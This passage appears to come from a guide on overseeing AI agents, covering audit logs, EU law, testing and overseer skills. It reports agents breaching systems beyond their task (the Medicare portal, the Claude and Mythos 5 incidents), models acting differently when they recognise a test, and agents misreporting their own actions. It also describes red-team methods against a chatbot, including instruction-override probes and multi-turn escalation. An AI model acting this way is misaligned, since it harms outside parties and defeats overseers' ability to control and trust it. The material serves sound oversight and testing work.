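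The proof needs three hashes for a log of eight entries, because halving eight three times leaves one. It needs about 20 for a million entries, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The auditor learns nothing about the other payments except those hashes. A similar short proof can show that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, so nobody has to recheck the whole log daily. As with a chain, the auditor must have obtained the root before any tampering.

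### What an intact log can leave out

Both methods protect entries after the log service receives them. Neither can show that the company logged everything, or that an entry was true when written. If the invoice agent bypasses the payment tool, the tool creates no entry, and the log still passes every hash check.

Numbering the requests helps, because a jump from 36 to 38 shows that one is missing from the log. The company can also make the payment server refuse any payment that it cannot log first, so that payments stop if the log service fails. Both measures cover only the payment routes that the company knows about. To find a payment made by another route, someone has to compare the log with a record that the agent's systems did not create, such as a bank statement. If the statement lists 41 payments and the log lists 40, the extra payment needs an explanation.

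### Volume, privacy and retention

At 2 kilobytes each, the audit entries for 5,000 actions a day would need only 10 megabytes. Storing the full model inputs would take about 1 gigabyte a day, a hundred times as much, if each action involves one model call of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) averaging four characters each. Most of this is repetition, because the application resends the earlier conversation with each call. Storing each document once and referring to it by its hash saves much of the space without losing the evidence.

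Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. They may hold customers' names, employees' messages and passwords that the agent came across, and someone who stole the logs could learn more than from any one of the original systems. The application should remove passwords before it writes an entry, because removing them later from a tamper-evident log is awkward.

Data protection law raises a similar difficulty, because it can require a company to erase personal data, but deleting a log entry would break the chain. One solution is to keep personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the log. The company can then delete the data and leave the chain intact. However, a plain hash of a bank account number offers little protection. A UK account number has eight digits, so a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match within minutes. The company should hash the number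 together with a long random value, and delete both when it erases the data.

Some records need to be kept longer than others. Engineers may need full model inputs for a few weeks, while UK companies generally have to keep accounting records for six years for tax purposes. Most importantly, an audit trail should be kept for longer than problems take to surface. If a supplier complains about a missing payment after 90 days, a company that keeps its logs for only 30 days will already have deleted the relevant entries.

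### What European law requires

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably fall outside this category. For systems inside it, three provisions matter once that part of the Act applies:

- Article 12 requires that the system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.
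- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer for the logs under the deployer's control.

A company that rents an agent from a vendor may control very few of the agent's logs. Its contract should give it access to the rest, because the Act leaves those with the vendor.

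Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. For other systems, the Act leaves more to judgement. Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source logging tool, reads Article 12 as requiring, in practice, tamper-evident records that link each action to the agent, the decision and the evidence behind it. Such records would be good practice for an agent that makes payments, but Article 12 mentions neither tamper evidence nor individual tool calls.

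Another participant in the discussion, Remy Wehrung, objected that recording actions diverts attention from why the company gave the agent its permissions. Sirkkavaara replied that nobody can check that justification without seeing what the agent did with the permissions. The log could reflect both points by linking the authority field in the invoice agent's entry to the policy and to a note of who approved it and why.

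ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, should eventually supply more detail. In 2025 it reached the draft stage at which national standards bodies vote, and European standards bodies have been working on a version to support the Act. Until the Commission formally recognises a final version, following the standard will not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act.

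### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without its full usual safeguards. The agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to a company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable".

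Emails and messages later released in parliament show how long each step took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline, in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, run by the agency Services Australia | – |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 days |
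| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tip-offs from the public | 29 days |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | Almost 36 hours |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 4 days |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past runs, so it evidently had usable records from June. Nobody had examined them closely enough to notice the problem. The delay also shows why both OpenAI and Services Australia needed to retain their records. If Services Australia had kept its server logs for only 60 days, it would have lost the entries from 19 June before the email arrived.

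The records needed to show exactly what the agent had done, and OpenAI's account of this changed. In the email, its security team wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. In its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said that the model had retrieved credentials, run commands and written files. The difference matters because an agency that knows its credentials were taken can replace them.

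Outsiders could not determine what had happened either. Martin (2026) reported on 25 September, in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, that neither side had released the agent's activity logs. Archived code from the portal suggested that the site directed visitors to an entrance that needed no login, so the agent might not have had to hack anything. OpenAI's statement three days later made that explanation less likely, but it was the company's account of its own agent. The agency confirmed the vulnerability, but this showed only what an intruder could do. To establish what the agent did, someone would have to compare OpenAI's records with the server's.

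Independent records did help with related incidents. Martin describes how Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, used a web-scanning service's public records to show that agents had probed other sites in May and June. Transluce linked these agents to OpenAI. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Anthropic said that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This result is reassuring only to the extent that the transcripts are complete and the review would have detected a breach.

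Unlike the records, a notification must reach someone who can act, soon enough to be useful. It must state which systems and credentials are at risk, what the sender has yet to check, and whom to call. OpenAI's email named the affected page and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email. OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

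Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government has also accepted recommendations to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines and to explore legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

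Much will depend on when the reporting deadline starts. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach after they become aware of it. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. Services Australia would still have learned of the breach 57 days after it happened, because a deadline that starts at discovery does not make a company check its logs.

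## Testing that limits, recovery and records work

OpenAI held records of the Medicare breach for weeks before anyone found the breach in them. People can likewise assume that a spending limit or a backup works until they need it and it fails. Assurance means having enough evidence to be confident that a control works as claimed.

### An assurance case for the invoice agent

An assurance case sets out those grounds so that someone else can challenge them. It contains a claim, an argument that derives the claim from more specific statements, evidence for each statement, and the conditions under which the case is no longer valid.

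Suppose the accounts manager wants to claim that the invoice agent cannot pay an unapproved supplier. The manager first has to define "unapproved". If it covered only names, a payment to a thief's account in Harrow Paper's name would not count as a breach, so the definition must include account numbers too. The case could then look like this:

| Statement | Evidence | The case lapses if |
|---|---|---|
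| All the agent's payments go through the payment server | A search for other bank credentials that the agent could reach; failed attempts to reach the bank directly; three months of bank statements that match the server's log | The agent gains a tool, a credential or access to another machine |
| The server refuses any supplier or account that is not on the approved list | Refused test payments, and bank records showing that no money moved | Anyone changes the server's software or rules |
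| The agent cannot change the list without a clerk's approval | Refused attempts to edit the list with the agent's credentials | Anyone changes the database's permissions or the approval gate |

The claim follows if three statements are true: the agent has one route to the bank, the server on that route checks the list, and the agent can't alter the list by itself. The case doesn't cover a clerk who approves a forged change of bank details, which requires separate evidence about people. The manager should also give the case an expiry date, perhaps six months away, because some changes will go unnoticed.

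Replacing the AI model would not affect the second statement, because the server applies the same rule to every request. It could affect the first, because a more capable model may find a forgotten password that the old one missed. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, advises them to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

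### Testing limits and gates

To test a limit, the tester should send forbidden requests straight to the payment server with the agent's token. Asking the agent to break the rules doesn't test the server if the model declines, because the server then receives no request.

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| £5,000 to an approved supplier | Payment |
| £5,000.01 to the same supplier | Refusal |
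| £900 to an approved supplier, with one digit of the account number changed | Refusal |
| £900 to a supplier whom the manager removed a minute ago | Refusal |
| Two simultaneous requests for £1,500, with £38,000 of the £40,000 daily limit already used | One payment and one refusal |
| £900 at 18:01, after the token has expired | Refusal |

The first request is included because a server that refused everything would pass most of the other tests. For each refusal, the tester should confirm with the bank's test service that no money moved, because software can return an error after an action has taken effect.

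IMDA also recommends testing the agent itself, including whether it completes the task, calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, handles errors, and asks for human approval when its procedures require it.

To test the approval gate, the tester proposes new bank details for a supplier, checks that the request appears on the clerk's screen, and has everyone ignore it. After two hours, the deputy should receive the request. After four, the software should refuse the change, and the database should still contain the old account number. The tester should then try to approve the request a minute too late, change the account number after approval, and switch off the approval service while a request is waiting. The new number should not reach the database in any of these cases.

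### Testing recovery and records

A message that last night's backup succeeded shows only that software wrote a file. For a better test, the company deletes the supplier database in an isolated copy of its systems and asks whoever is on call to restore it. The tester measures how long staff would have been unable to work and how much data the company would have lost. Suppose the database fails at 11:00, someone notices at 11:40, and it is back at 14:00 from a backup made at 02:00. The company would lose three hours of work and nine hours of changes. More frequent backups would reduce the lost changes but not the lost working time.

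The tester should also compare the restored records with the originals and use the agent's credentials to try to delete the backup. That attempt would have exposed the problem at PocketOS in advance.

To test the records, the company gives the log and one payment reference to an investigator who had no part in the payment. The investigator has to work out from these alone what happened and who authorised it. The company then checks the answers against the bank's records and the recollections of the people involved. If the investigator has to ask a colleague what the clerk's screen displayed, the log is incomplete.

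Investigators often have no reference to start from, so the company should test its searches too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged.

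The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the search works, though four is a small sample. The invoice agent's overseers could run a similar check by making a few test payments outside the payment tool and seeing whether the monthly comparison with the bank statement finds them.

### Keeping tests contained

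Anthropic's four incidents happened because a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately enabled internet access for a test that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming most of its evaluations, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed their design, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

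A test of the invoice agent carries smaller risks, but it can still send a real supplier a false promise of payment. The test system should use the bank's test service and send all supplier emails to a mailbox the company owns.

### Knovel's test of City Developments' agent

City Developments, a Singapore property company, built a chatbot that lets managers query business data from their phones. A supervisor agent checks the user's role and passes each question to an agent for the relevant domain: property, finance, commercial or hospitality. Before the launch, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether users could obtain data from domains closed to them. *CityInsights*, a case study in the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026), describes the results.

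Knovel used seven accounts with different rights, which gave 28 combinations of account and domain. The testers asked for data inside and outside each account's rights, and sometimes for both in one question. They held long conversations from restricted accounts, moving gradually towards forbidden data. A property user might end up asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. They also posed as auditors, told the chatbot to ignore its instructions, and gave it partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct the errors. The work covered about 1,000 interactions and took Knovel about 240 hours, including a second round of tests. City Developments' technical team spent about 50 hours on preparation.

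The chatbot generally blocked direct attacks. In a new conversation, it also refused an indirect request for restricted data. But it complied when the testers made the same request after several legitimate questions. The attack needed both the earlier questions and the indirect wording, so testing each separately would have missed it.

The accuracy tests also found that the chatbot gave one property's average remaining lease as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 years in another, and sometimes answered "unknown" when the database held the figure. After City Developments fixed these faults, the second round confirmed that the original attacks no longer worked and that the numbers were consistent. However, the chatbot now refused to explain how it had reached its answers, although it had given explanations before.

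The system was probably weak because it relied on a model to identify which domain a question concerned. If the database itself had checked the user's rights on every query, the question's wording would not have mattered.

The case study doesn't report how many tests failed, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot leaked data once or fifty times. Even if the testers had spread all 1,000 interactions evenly, each combination would have received only about 36, and many interactions tested accuracy instead of access. The second round shows that the fixes stopped known attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop new ones.

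### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends the invoice agent 300 forged invoices and it handles every one correctly. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in 20. For large numbers of trials, 3 divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

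| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 1,000 forged invoices at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The calculation suits a model's judgement, which can vary between runs. A fixed rule in the payment server should give the same answer to the same request, so repeating one request 300 times adds little, and testing both sides of every limit is more useful.

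Agent trials are often not independent. The tester may have produced the 300 invoices from 30 templates, ten from each. If the agent gets either all ten invoices from a template right or all ten wrong, the test amounts to 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5 per cent. For weaker correlation, a common approximation is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55, and the bound is about 5 per cent. Using more templates would lower the bound much faster than producing more invoices from the same templates.

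The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test, and an attacker can choose a different mix. Suppose the agent always accepts one type of forgery, but that type makes up only 1 in 10,000 of the invoices the tester samples from. A random sample of 300 would miss it 97 per cent of the time, and a fraudster who discovered it would send only that type. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each forgery had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one payment.

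Testers therefore have to look for the worst case deliberately, as Knovel did by combining tactics. They could start with *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and possible defences that NIST (2026) published on 9 November. It is open for comment until 18 December.

### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work, but it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Monitoring the agent at work is only a partial remedy. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening.

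A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and, in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. This is a serious gap, because the percentage alone doesn't show whether the tests make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

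A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than usual. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in AISI's experiments because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A model may behave worse because it thinks nobody real can be hurt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's original test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation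 is a simulation.

For the invoice agent, recognising a test matters most where safety depends on the model's judgement, such as what it promises in an email. It matters much less for the payment ceiling, because the server rejects a payment of £5,000.01 whether or not the model recognises the test. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real invoices from previous months with a few forgeries among them, though they can't be sure that this works.

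### Staged rollout and retesting

Because tests can't reproduce everything, IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, for example by starting with trained users, a few trusted tools or lower-risk systems. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) did all three with its coding agents, which it began introducing in October 2025 after testing them against common failures and threats. At first, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and they could not connect them to outside tool servers or use them on critical infrastructure. During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and had testers attack the controls it planned for outside tools. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

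The accounts manager could first have the invoice agent propose payments while clerks still make them. The agent might then pay ten long-standing suppliers up to £500 each. The manager should decide in advance which results would justify the next stage, since it is tempting to relax the standard once the agent is saving time. Live work exposes the agent to ordinary invoices that no tester thought of, but it may include few attacks, so three months without an incident are weak evidence that the agent can resist fraud.

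Later changes can invalidate earlier test results. IMDA suggests that companies define which events trigger a review, such as a new model, modified tools, a change in the business, unusual behaviour or new regulations. It allows a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to the agent's instructions, and recommends a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. But companies cannot easily tell beforehand which changes are minor. City Developments' fix for one fault disabled the chatbot's explanations, and only a repeat of the earlier tests revealed this. A company should run all its automated tests after every change.

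### Independent assessment

People who build a control tend to test it for the failures they had in mind when they built it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators, but their guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

Assessors are less independent if the company they are assessing controls what they can see or publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't confirm the underlying evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review. The reviewers disclosed both limits, and said that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed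 none of their conclusions.

Apollo Research proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI developers to test specific safety claims, and has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) suggests six claims to test about the AI systems that monitor a developer's own agents. These include that the monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and are themselves trusted. The proposal resembles an assurance case in which outsiders collect the evidence.

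### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, or *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system* (2023), is an international standard for how organisations of any size manage the AI systems they provide or use. It requires them to assess the risks and impacts of those systems, plan changes, ensure that staff are competent, monitor performance, carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct problems. The 2023 edition is still current. In March 2026, the European standards body CEN approved it unchanged as a European standard, and national bodies had until September to adopt it.

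The standard lets each organisation choose its specific management processes. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a system for finding and correcting faults, but not that its payment server rejects unapproved suppliers, so a customer should ask for the test results as well.

NIST's control overlays would be more specific. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to one kind of system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents, but NIST has published neither. The only overlay it has outlined in detail, in January 2026, is for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. NIST says the overlays will be optional. For now, a company that wants to follow NIST has to choose its own controls for agents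 from the general catalogue.

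## What overseers must know and be able to do

A database that passes every test will still record forged bank details if a clerk approves them, so the controls depend on what people know and can do. The best evidence on this so far comes from programming, where people already supervise agents every day.

### How developers supervise their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on 17 hour-long interviews with experienced software developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. They described four kinds of oversight.

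Prior control takes place before the agent receives a task. Developers write standing instructions, restrict the agent's autonomy and list files it must never delete. One developer called the instruction file "the most important asset". Others kept the default settings, and one couldn't choose the model because another team had set up the agent.

In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan and divide the work into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer learned to do this after an agent made a technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and made a conflicting one elsewhere. It is hard to know how much to spell out, because experienced developers take requirements such as security for granted, while an agent may ignore anything they leave unstated.

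The developers rarely monitored the agent live. Most never deliberately read its reasoning while it worked, and some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterwards. They looked more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code in a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review was slow because they hadn't written the code themselves. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Each time an agent fixed a fault, developers felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have altered something else.

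The developers took shortcuts to save time. They judged the agent's work by its plan, accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed the output, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. An accounts clerk could easily do the same by approving a batch of payments because the agent's description is sensible and the totals add up. Neither check would show that one of the accounts belongs to a thief. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents that read the same forged invoice may well agree on the wrong account.

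The researchers disagreed at first about whether these shortcuts were risky or a reasonable way of coping, and settled on "imperfect-yet-necessary". That seems fair for relying on tests, though several developers pointed out that the tests must be good. Trust in unfamiliar areas is harder to defend. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided the code "looked legit" and released it.

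Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The other five reported similar experiences, but the sample represents well-resourced technology companies better than it represents an accounts department. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may explain why they rarely watched the agents work. The interviews record only what the developers said they did, and provide no figures for how many errors their shortcuts let through.

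### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, an adequate understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A clerk who understands that a request is fraudulent but can't refuse it lacks the power to change the outcome. If the clerk can refuse it but only wants to clear the queue, their intentions don't fit the role.

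*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions. Its framework, which came out of a seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the AI system, its users and the rules they work under. The oversight layer consists of the people who monitor and intervene, along with their own tools and rules.

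The oversight layer has at least three parts. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. For the invoice agent, the clerk who approves a change of bank details works in real time, the finance director who sets the limits is a systemic overseer, and the auditor mostly checks compliance. One person may hold several roles. Overseers also need a way to pass problems to one another. A clerk who receives a third forged invoice in a week can refuse it, but only the finance director can tighten the policy.

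Gaube and colleagues break understanding down into whether the relevant information is available to the overseer, whether the overseer notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. If the approval screen shows that an account number is one day old, a clerk might overlook the date, or see it and not realise that a new account is a warning sign. To intervene, the clerk also needs authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention that is practical at that moment.

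The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who made each decision revealed that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other. This is good evidence that the template helps people find gaps in a design, but the trials did not measure whether it reduces harm.

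### When training is the wrong remedy

If a clerk approves a forged change of bank details, the company may be tempted to send the clerk on a course. That helps only if the clerk lacked knowledge or skill. The same mistake can have other causes:

| What went wrong | What the clerk lacked | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk did not know that a new account number calls for a phone call to the supplier | Competence | Training and practice |
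| The screen showed only "Update supplier record 5512" | Information | A clearer approval request |
| The clerk had 90 seconds for each request | Time | Fewer requests or more staff |
| The clerk suspected fraud, but only a manager could refuse a request | Authority | The power to refuse |
| The clerk stopped reading after the 200th request of the day | Self-control | Shorter shifts and fewer requests |
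| The clerk's bonus depended on the number of approvals | Fitting intentions | A different bonus |

One way to find the cause of the clerk's mistake is to ask whether a colleague known to be good at the job would probably have made it too, given the same screen, workload and powers. If so, more training for the clerk is unlikely to prevent the next one. The causes can overlap, since a more competent clerk might have noticed that the request was too vague and asked for the invoice.

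Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to do it. In the fourth row, the clerk's name would appear in the log as the person who handled the request, although the clerk never had a real choice.

### Five roles and the skills they need

The five jobs in overseeing the invoice agent require different abilities. The table describes skills that someone else could observe, because a requirement such as "understands AI risk" is too vague to check.

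| Role | Must know | Must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit-setter | The agent's tools and permissions, and the loss the company could bear | Read a permission policy and predict which requests the server will allow | Notices that the agent may email any address on file, and asks who can edit that file |
| Approver | What normal invoices look like, common frauds, and how long each action remains reversible | Check a fact with a source the agent did not supply, and refuse when the check fails | Calls Harrow Paper on its old number before the 17:00 payment run |
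| Monitor | Normal volumes, busy periods and typical agent failures | Distinguish a fault from a busy day, and pause the agent | Sees the agent open one invoice 60 times in an hour, and pauses it |
| Incident responder | The agent's credentials, its unfinished work, and whom to call at the bank | Stop the agent safely, preserve the evidence and recover money | Blocks new payments, then asks the bank to hold those due at 17:00 |
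| Auditor | The policy in force at the time, and which system wrote each record | Reconstruct an event and say which parts remain uncertain | Finds that a clerk approved a change after four seconds, too soon for a phone call |

**Reading a permission policy** includes knowing which rules the software enforces. The invoice agent's policy allows it to email suppliers, at the address on file, to confirm a payment. The person who sets the agent's limits should see that software can enforce the address, but that keeping the content to a payment confirmation depends on the model's judgement. An examiner could test this skill by giving that person ten sample requests, asking which ones the server will allow, and then sending the requests to a test server to check the answers.

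**Judging reversibility** requires considering more than the sum of money. Suppose a clerk has to rank three requests by risk: a £4,000 payment to a long-standing account, scheduled for 17:00; the deletion of a duplicate supplier record; and a change to a supplier's email address. The email change may be the most dangerous, although the payment looks more serious, because confirmations and queries will now go to the new address, and a fraudster who controls it can answer them. The clerk can cancel the payment until 17:00, and the database keeps deleted records for 30 days.

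**Recognising typical agent failures** requires overseers to drop some habits learned from supervising people. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described agents that forgot earlier decisions, made changes nobody had requested, and referred to parts of a program that did not exist. One estimated that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and said it was "very confident" even then. The invoice agent might subtract a credit note in the morning and pay it as an invoice in the afternoon, or cite an order number that it has made up. An agent can describe an invented order as neatly as a real one, so untidy work, which overseers often use as a sign of carelessness in people, is a poor guide to an agent's mistakes.

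**Stopping safely** involves more than closing the program. If the agent stops just after scheduling a payment, the bank will still send the money at 17:00, and the accounts will contain no record of it. The responder could proceed in this order:

1. Suspend the agent's rights at the payment server, which blocks new payments even if the agent keeps running.
2. Stop the agent and any other agents it has started.
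3. Ask the bank to hold payments that have not yet gone out.
4. Save the logs and the agent's working context, since a restart may erase them.
5. List unfinished work, such as invoices marked "being paid" that have no entry in the accounts.

Unlike an instruction to stop, the first step does not rely on the agent's cooperation. The last step matters because starting again, as one of the developers did, may waste an hour with a coding agent but may lead an invoice agent to pay the same supplier twice.

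**Reconstructing events** requires the auditor to keep records separate from explanations. If a clerk approved a change four seconds after seeing the request, a good auditor would report that the clerk could not have called the supplier in that time. The auditor would not say whether the clerk had spoken to the supplier earlier that day until they had checked the telephone records.

### Knowledge of the work or knowledge of agents

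Companies choosing overseers have to decide whether to teach accountants about agents or put people who understand agents in charge of payments.

Domain expertise helps because it gives an overseer a way to check an agent's work without relying on the agent's own account. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they usually had to trust the model when it used a software library they didn't know. An experienced accounts clerk checking an invoice has less need to trust the agent. The clerk may know that Harrow Paper never charges for delivery, or that its finance office is closed on the day someone supposedly called from it. This knowledge also stays useful for longer than knowledge of a model's weaknesses, which may be out of date within a year, because invoice fraud changes more slowly than models do.

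Those who consider knowledge of agents most important can reply that domain experts look for the wrong mistakes. For example, a clerk who has spent twenty years checking colleagues' work assumes that a detailed explanation means somebody did the checking. Developers said that knowing what an agent usually gets right or wrong helped them plan its work. Gaube and colleagues likewise observe that oversight increasingly requires people to understand how models behave and fail, especially where several agents interact.

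The Mills Review, a report on AI in retail financial services, describes people moving from performing individual tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Someone who grants permissions to an agent needs to know what it will do with them, which accounting experience doesn't teach.

What overseers need to know depends largely on whether they can see the error in the action itself. A wrong account number is visible, so approvers mainly need to know about suppliers and fraud. Limit-setters and incident responders need to understand agents well because they deal with errors that the action doesn't show, such as a dangerous combination of permissions or an instruction hidden in an invoice's text. Monitors need some of both kinds of knowledge. Even approvers should know that an agent's confidence is weak evidence that it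 is right. Measuring how much either kind of knowledge raises the catch rate requires experiments, because interviews can't establish it.

A company can also combine two people's knowledge. The finance director could choose the payment ceiling, and an engineer could confirm that the server enforces it. They would need to write down who checks what, or they might have the problem that the hiring exercise revealed.

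### Duties under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU AI Act concern the competence of overseers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, so older guides often give the wrong dates and, for Article 4, the wrong duty.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Which agents | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy | All | Since 2 February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 |
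| 14 | Providers | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | High-risk only | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(2) | Deployers | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them | High-risk only | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new version, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's technical knowledge and experience. Employers no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The regulation's preamble explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden for smaller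 ones.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the old wording already required only best efforts, but the article is now less useful for judging competence. A company that held a course and recorded who attended could reasonably argue that it had complied, even if the clerk who approves payments learned very little.

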